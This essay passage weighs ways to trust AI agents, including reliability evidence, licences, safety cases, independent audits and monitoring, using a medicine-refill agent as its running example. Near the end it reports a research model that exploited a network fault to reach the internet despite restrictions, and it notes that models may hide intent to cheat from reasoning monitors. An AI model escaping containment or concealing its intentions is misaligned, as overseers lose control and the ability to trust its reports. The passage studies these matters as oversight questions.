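Trusting something may not require knowing how it works. Millions of people take paracetamol without knowing how it works, and researchers still argue about the mechanism. *Computational reliabilism* similarly extends the reliabilist view of testimony to a program's output, whether or not anyone can follow the steps that produced it. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek first developed the view for computer simulations, and *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) contrasts it with the demand for transparency.

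Reliabilists need evidence that the process is reliable, and Durán and Pozzi sort this evidence into "reliability indicators":

- *Technical performance.* This covers how people designed, coded and tested the system, and how they collected its data. For the medicine agent, it includes the error rate on letters and the method the company used to measure it.
- *Scientific practice.* The system should put accepted theories and findings to work. An agent that checks doses against an established guideline does better here than one that follows whatever it has read.
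- *Acceptance after debate.* Other experts should have had a chance to attack the results. When a system from the company BenevolentAI suggested the drug baricitinib for COVID-19, critics warned that it might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team agreed to be cautious about recommending it for them.

Supporters of transparency want to see how the system reached its answer. Nobody can follow everything that happens in a large neural network, so in practice they settle for partial explanations. Durán and Pozzi describe a program that classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income, although he had $14,000 in capital gains and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 report low incomes. A method that measures each input's influence attributed the result mainly to his marital status, relationship and education, rather than to his nationality.

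That is something you would want to know about a human official, and an overall accuracy figure wouldn't have revealed it. But Durán and Pozzi object that the explanation comes from another program, which may be biased or mistaken, so you need a reason to believe that program too. If the reason is an explanation from a third program, you then need a reason to believe the third, and so on.

I think this objection proves less than it seems to, because you can test an explanation without explaining it. For example, you can change the man's marital status, leave everything else alone, and see whether the classification changes. An explanatory method that passes many such tests has a track record of its own. Likewise, the lie-detecting probe's error rates are evidence of its reliability even if no one understands why that particular weighted sum correlates with lying. A reliabilist therefore has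 no reason to reject explanations as one more indicator of reliability.

Durán and Pozzi discuss a program said to recognise criminals from photographs of their faces, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. They use it to argue that you can see how a classification came about without understanding criminality. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, in *Calling Bullshit* (2020), suggest that the program may have learned to recognise smiles, because the photographs of criminals and non-criminals came from different sources. More test photographs from the same sources would only have confirmed the 95%, so someone had to ask what the program was responding to.

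Reliabilism has other difficulties. Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one that gives valid outputs "more often than not", so a medicine agent that is wrong 49% of the time would qualify. You would need a much higher standard for a blood thinner. They also ask whether doctors may keep relying on a cancer system after it has told one patient with cancer that he is healthy. The system's average accuracy is still excellent, but that average doesn't show how bad the failures are or whom they affect. Finally, you never have all the indicators, so the few you have may influence you too much, a problem Durán and Pozzi call "the tyranny of the few".

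The reliabilist approach seems broadly right to me for judging competence, but it works for judging motive only to the extent that motive has already affected the results. An agent that orders refills honestly until its company introduces a commission would have excellent reliability indicators until then.

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) argues that you should defer to a reliable AI system by default, but hold back when the question lies outside what the system has been shown to do well, when it has a pattern of errors, when a comparably reliable source disagrees, or when you know something it probably didn't consider. Suppose the agent reads 98% of letters correctly and you read 80%. If you overrule it whenever you disagree, you will be right only 80% of the time, so you should usually defer to it. But if your father mentions on the telephone that he has started taking St John's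 wort, which can interfere with blood thinners, you should ring the clinic even if the agent read Tuesday's letter perfectly.

### References and licences

You will probably never run a probe, just as you don't test care workers yourself. When you choose a care worker, you look at a certificate, ring a former employer and assume that a regulator would have struck off anyone dangerous. Manzini and colleagues report that some philosophers call this *confidence* and distinguish it from trust. You may know nothing about a surgeon's motives but still expect good treatment, because training, professional rules and the law govern what surgeons do. On this view, you should depend on assurances when you can't judge the other side's motives, particularly if their interests may conflict with yours.

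A licence keeps out some people who can't do the job and gives the others something to lose, but it can fail completely. Zholia Alemi worked as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without being qualified, and her patients no doubt assumed that somebody had checked her credentials.

Manzini and colleagues propose gathering evidence about AI assistants at three levels. They want it to cover the competence and *alignment* (fit with the user's values and interests) of both the assistant and its developer. I added the comparison with the care worker in this table.

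| Level | Evidence about an AI assistant | Closest thing for a care worker | Why you need more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Safety research, tests throughout development, studies of how people use it | Her training and trial shifts | Complex systems surprise their makers, who can't foresee every use |
| Organisation | Published principles, internal review, a separate testing team, monitoring after release | Her firm's supervision and complaints procedure | The organisation has its own goals, including profit |
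| Third parties | Outside audits, regulation, ways for users to get redress | Licensing, inspection, courts | Several companies may share responsibility for one assistant |

A company's charter of principles is much weaker evidence than a precise claim that an outsider could refute. Any company can publish a charter, and Manzini and colleagues mention the complaint that signing one brings immediate credit while breaking it often has few consequences. By the reasoning about signals, a charter therefore does little to separate careful companies from careless ones. "We care about accuracy" commits a company to very little. If the company instead claims "fewer than two wrong doses in 10,000 on these letters" and publishes the letters, an outsider can quickly check whether that is true.

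*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to individual answers. It proposes that an agent should be competent, behave as an intellectually honest person would, and make *falsifiable* claims, meaning claims set out so that someone could show them to be wrong. The agent would list its sources, say how it weighed conflicting evidence, and state what would change its conclusion. For your father, the answer might be "3 mg, from the third paragraph of Tuesday's letter, unless the clinic has written since", which you could easily check yourself.

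They also suggest giving agents credentials that are hard to forge and that record who owns the agent, which model version it runs on and what data the model mainly learned from. You could tell from such a credential whether the company had replaced the model overnight. It would identify the agent but, unlike a nursing licence, wouldn't show whether the agent is any good.

Marchal and colleagues sidestep the question of motives by arguing that an agent which reliably behaves honestly does the job of an honest person, whatever its internal states. That is fair, but the argument depends on the agent being reliable. They also observe that present agents pursue accuracy mostly as a means to something else, such as checking that a citation exists because training rewarded correct citations. Their argument therefore doesn't solve the problem of reward-seeking.

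### The case for the defence

Companies have begun to borrow a more demanding form of vouching, the *safety case*, from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Someone has to explain why the system's test scores mean that it won't do serious harm, rather than just list them.

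Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, describes writing an early safety case in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. His team ended up defending a few dozen small claims instead of three big ones. They identified nine ways the model might cause harm and wrote a couple of pages on each, explaining why the evidence showed the risk was low.

This makes it much easier for a critic to find the weak step, but it also makes it easy to be overconfident. If an argument needs 30 separate claims to be true, and each has an independent 99% chance, the argument has only a 74% chance of holding. It is stronger if the claims back one another up, so that one can be false without the conclusion failing. The nine pathways are also only the ones somebody thought of, so there may be others.

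OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an aspiration and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. By November the company was describing overlapping safeguards, with one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before public release. The safeguards include alignment with the developers' intentions, limits on what the model can access, filters that block dangerous actions, and monitoring.

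OpenAI relies on different safeguards at different stages, 日本時事新聞 reports. During research, OpenAI says, it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, so it depends mainly on cutting the model off from the internet and monitoring it. Once employees use the model for real work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's code. After public release, the number and variety of uses grow enormously. At those two later stages, the company has to rely much more on alignment. Containment can therefore replace knowledge of what a model is inclined to do while the model stays contained, but your father's agent would be no use to him under those conditions.

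### When you are trusting the company

If you test the agent yourself on last month's letters, you are relying mostly on the agent, but if you read on a company's website that its product made two mistakes in 10,000 doses, you are also trusting whoever counted the mistakes. One way to check whether you are trusting the company is to imagine learning that it had lied about something else, such as the product's battery life. If that would make you doubt the error count, some of your trust is in the company.

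A well-meaning company can make a bad AI agent, and testing could show that a dishonest company had made a good one. The position Durán and Pozzi describe, that trust in AI is always trust in the people who design and develop it, therefore goes too far. But the makers' motives matter even when the machine has none. Volkswagen, which Manzini and colleagues mention as a company that betrayed its customers, fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The difference was exposed only when emissions were measured on the open road.

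Lange suggests that AI authorities may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they work without social or economic pressure. But a machine with no stake of its own can still serve its makers' interests, as with the commission on refills. Manzini and colleagues imagine an assistant that you treat as a friend with good taste in holidays, although its makers designed it to favour hotels and airlines that had paid for this. To find out about such an arrangement, you may have to ask several companies, since the firm that sells your father's agent may not have access to the inner workings of the model it rents from someone else.

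Outside auditors have interests too, and these can affect what they report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that instead assigned auditors to some factories at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. They were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing how auditors were paid.

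Suppose a careful company passes an audit 95% of the time. A careless one passes 20% of the time if the auditor is independent, but 70% of the time if the auditor wants to be hired again. With the independent auditor, a careful company is 4.75 times as likely to pass as a careless one. With the other auditor, it is only about 1.4 times as likely, although the certificate would look the same.

AI companies have dealt with part of this problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. This removes the incentive to give favorable results for money, but not the incentive to please the company in order to be invited back. OpenAI also reviews and approves what assessors publish, which it says is to protect confidential information and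 ensure accuracy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies gave the evaluation group access to their most capable internal models, and then approved which non-public information it could disclose. Companies have good reasons for such rules, since a report might reveal how to misuse a model. But readers can't tell from a published report what the company asked the assessors to leave out.

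In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under protocols covering conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. OpenAI has also backed a California bill on standards for AI auditors. Nursing regulators have had such standards for generations, long enough for people to find out which ones work.

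Even a frank auditor can only advise. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group recommended safeguards, but the company's leadership could reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversaw the decision. Someone has to decide, but this arrangement requires trusting the leadership as well as the testers.

Who writes the standards also matters. Manzini, Marchal and most of their co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, which builds AI assistants. This is a reason to check their frameworks for omissions, though it matters less than it would for test results, because readers can judge an argument for themselves.

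### Does checking replace trust?

An objection to this approach is that if you test the agent, inspect it, audit its maker and monitor every dose, you don't trust it at all. Manzini and colleagues themselves accept that the more evidence you have, the less you need to trust. Durán and Pozzi describe an account on which trusting an AI means relying on it without monitoring it.

The objection has some force against monitoring, but much less against evidence that you gather beforehand. If you ring the care worker's former employer on Monday and leave her alone with the tablets on Tuesday, you are still trusting her on Tuesday, with better reason than if you hadn't rung. A camera over the kitchen table is different, because it replaces some of the trust you would otherwise need. I don't see why you should mind that, if the camera works and your father doesn't object to it, since your aim was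 for him to get his tablets rather than to trust the agent.

Monitoring doesn't catch everything, and someone has to check what it records. On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI research model that should have had no internet access found a fault in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Even a control that fast can't undo what a system has already done, such as giving your father the wrong tablet.

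Monitoring can also depend on the system being monitored. OpenAI assesses how easy its models are to monitor, and gives the example that a model that writes down its intention to cheat in its reasoning is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning are therefore trusting it, to a modest degree, to remain candid there.

The other checks depend on people. Engineers choose the test letters, auditors decide what counts as a failure, and managers decide whether to act on the result. Each of them could be careless or have a reason to ignore a problem, and if you appoint someone to check on them, you have to trust that person too. This looks like the regress that Durán and Pozzi raised against transparency, and it has a similar solution. It is enough to have several checkers who are unlikely to fail in the same way, even if none of them is beyond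 suspicion. They might include an engineer who wants the product to sell, an auditor whom the engineer can't dismiss, and a pharmacist who has never heard of either of them.

You could also ask your sister to count the tablets when she visits on Wednesday. She may miscount, and she won't know what happens on Thursday, but she earns nothing from refills and doesn't need anyone's approval to tell you what she finds.
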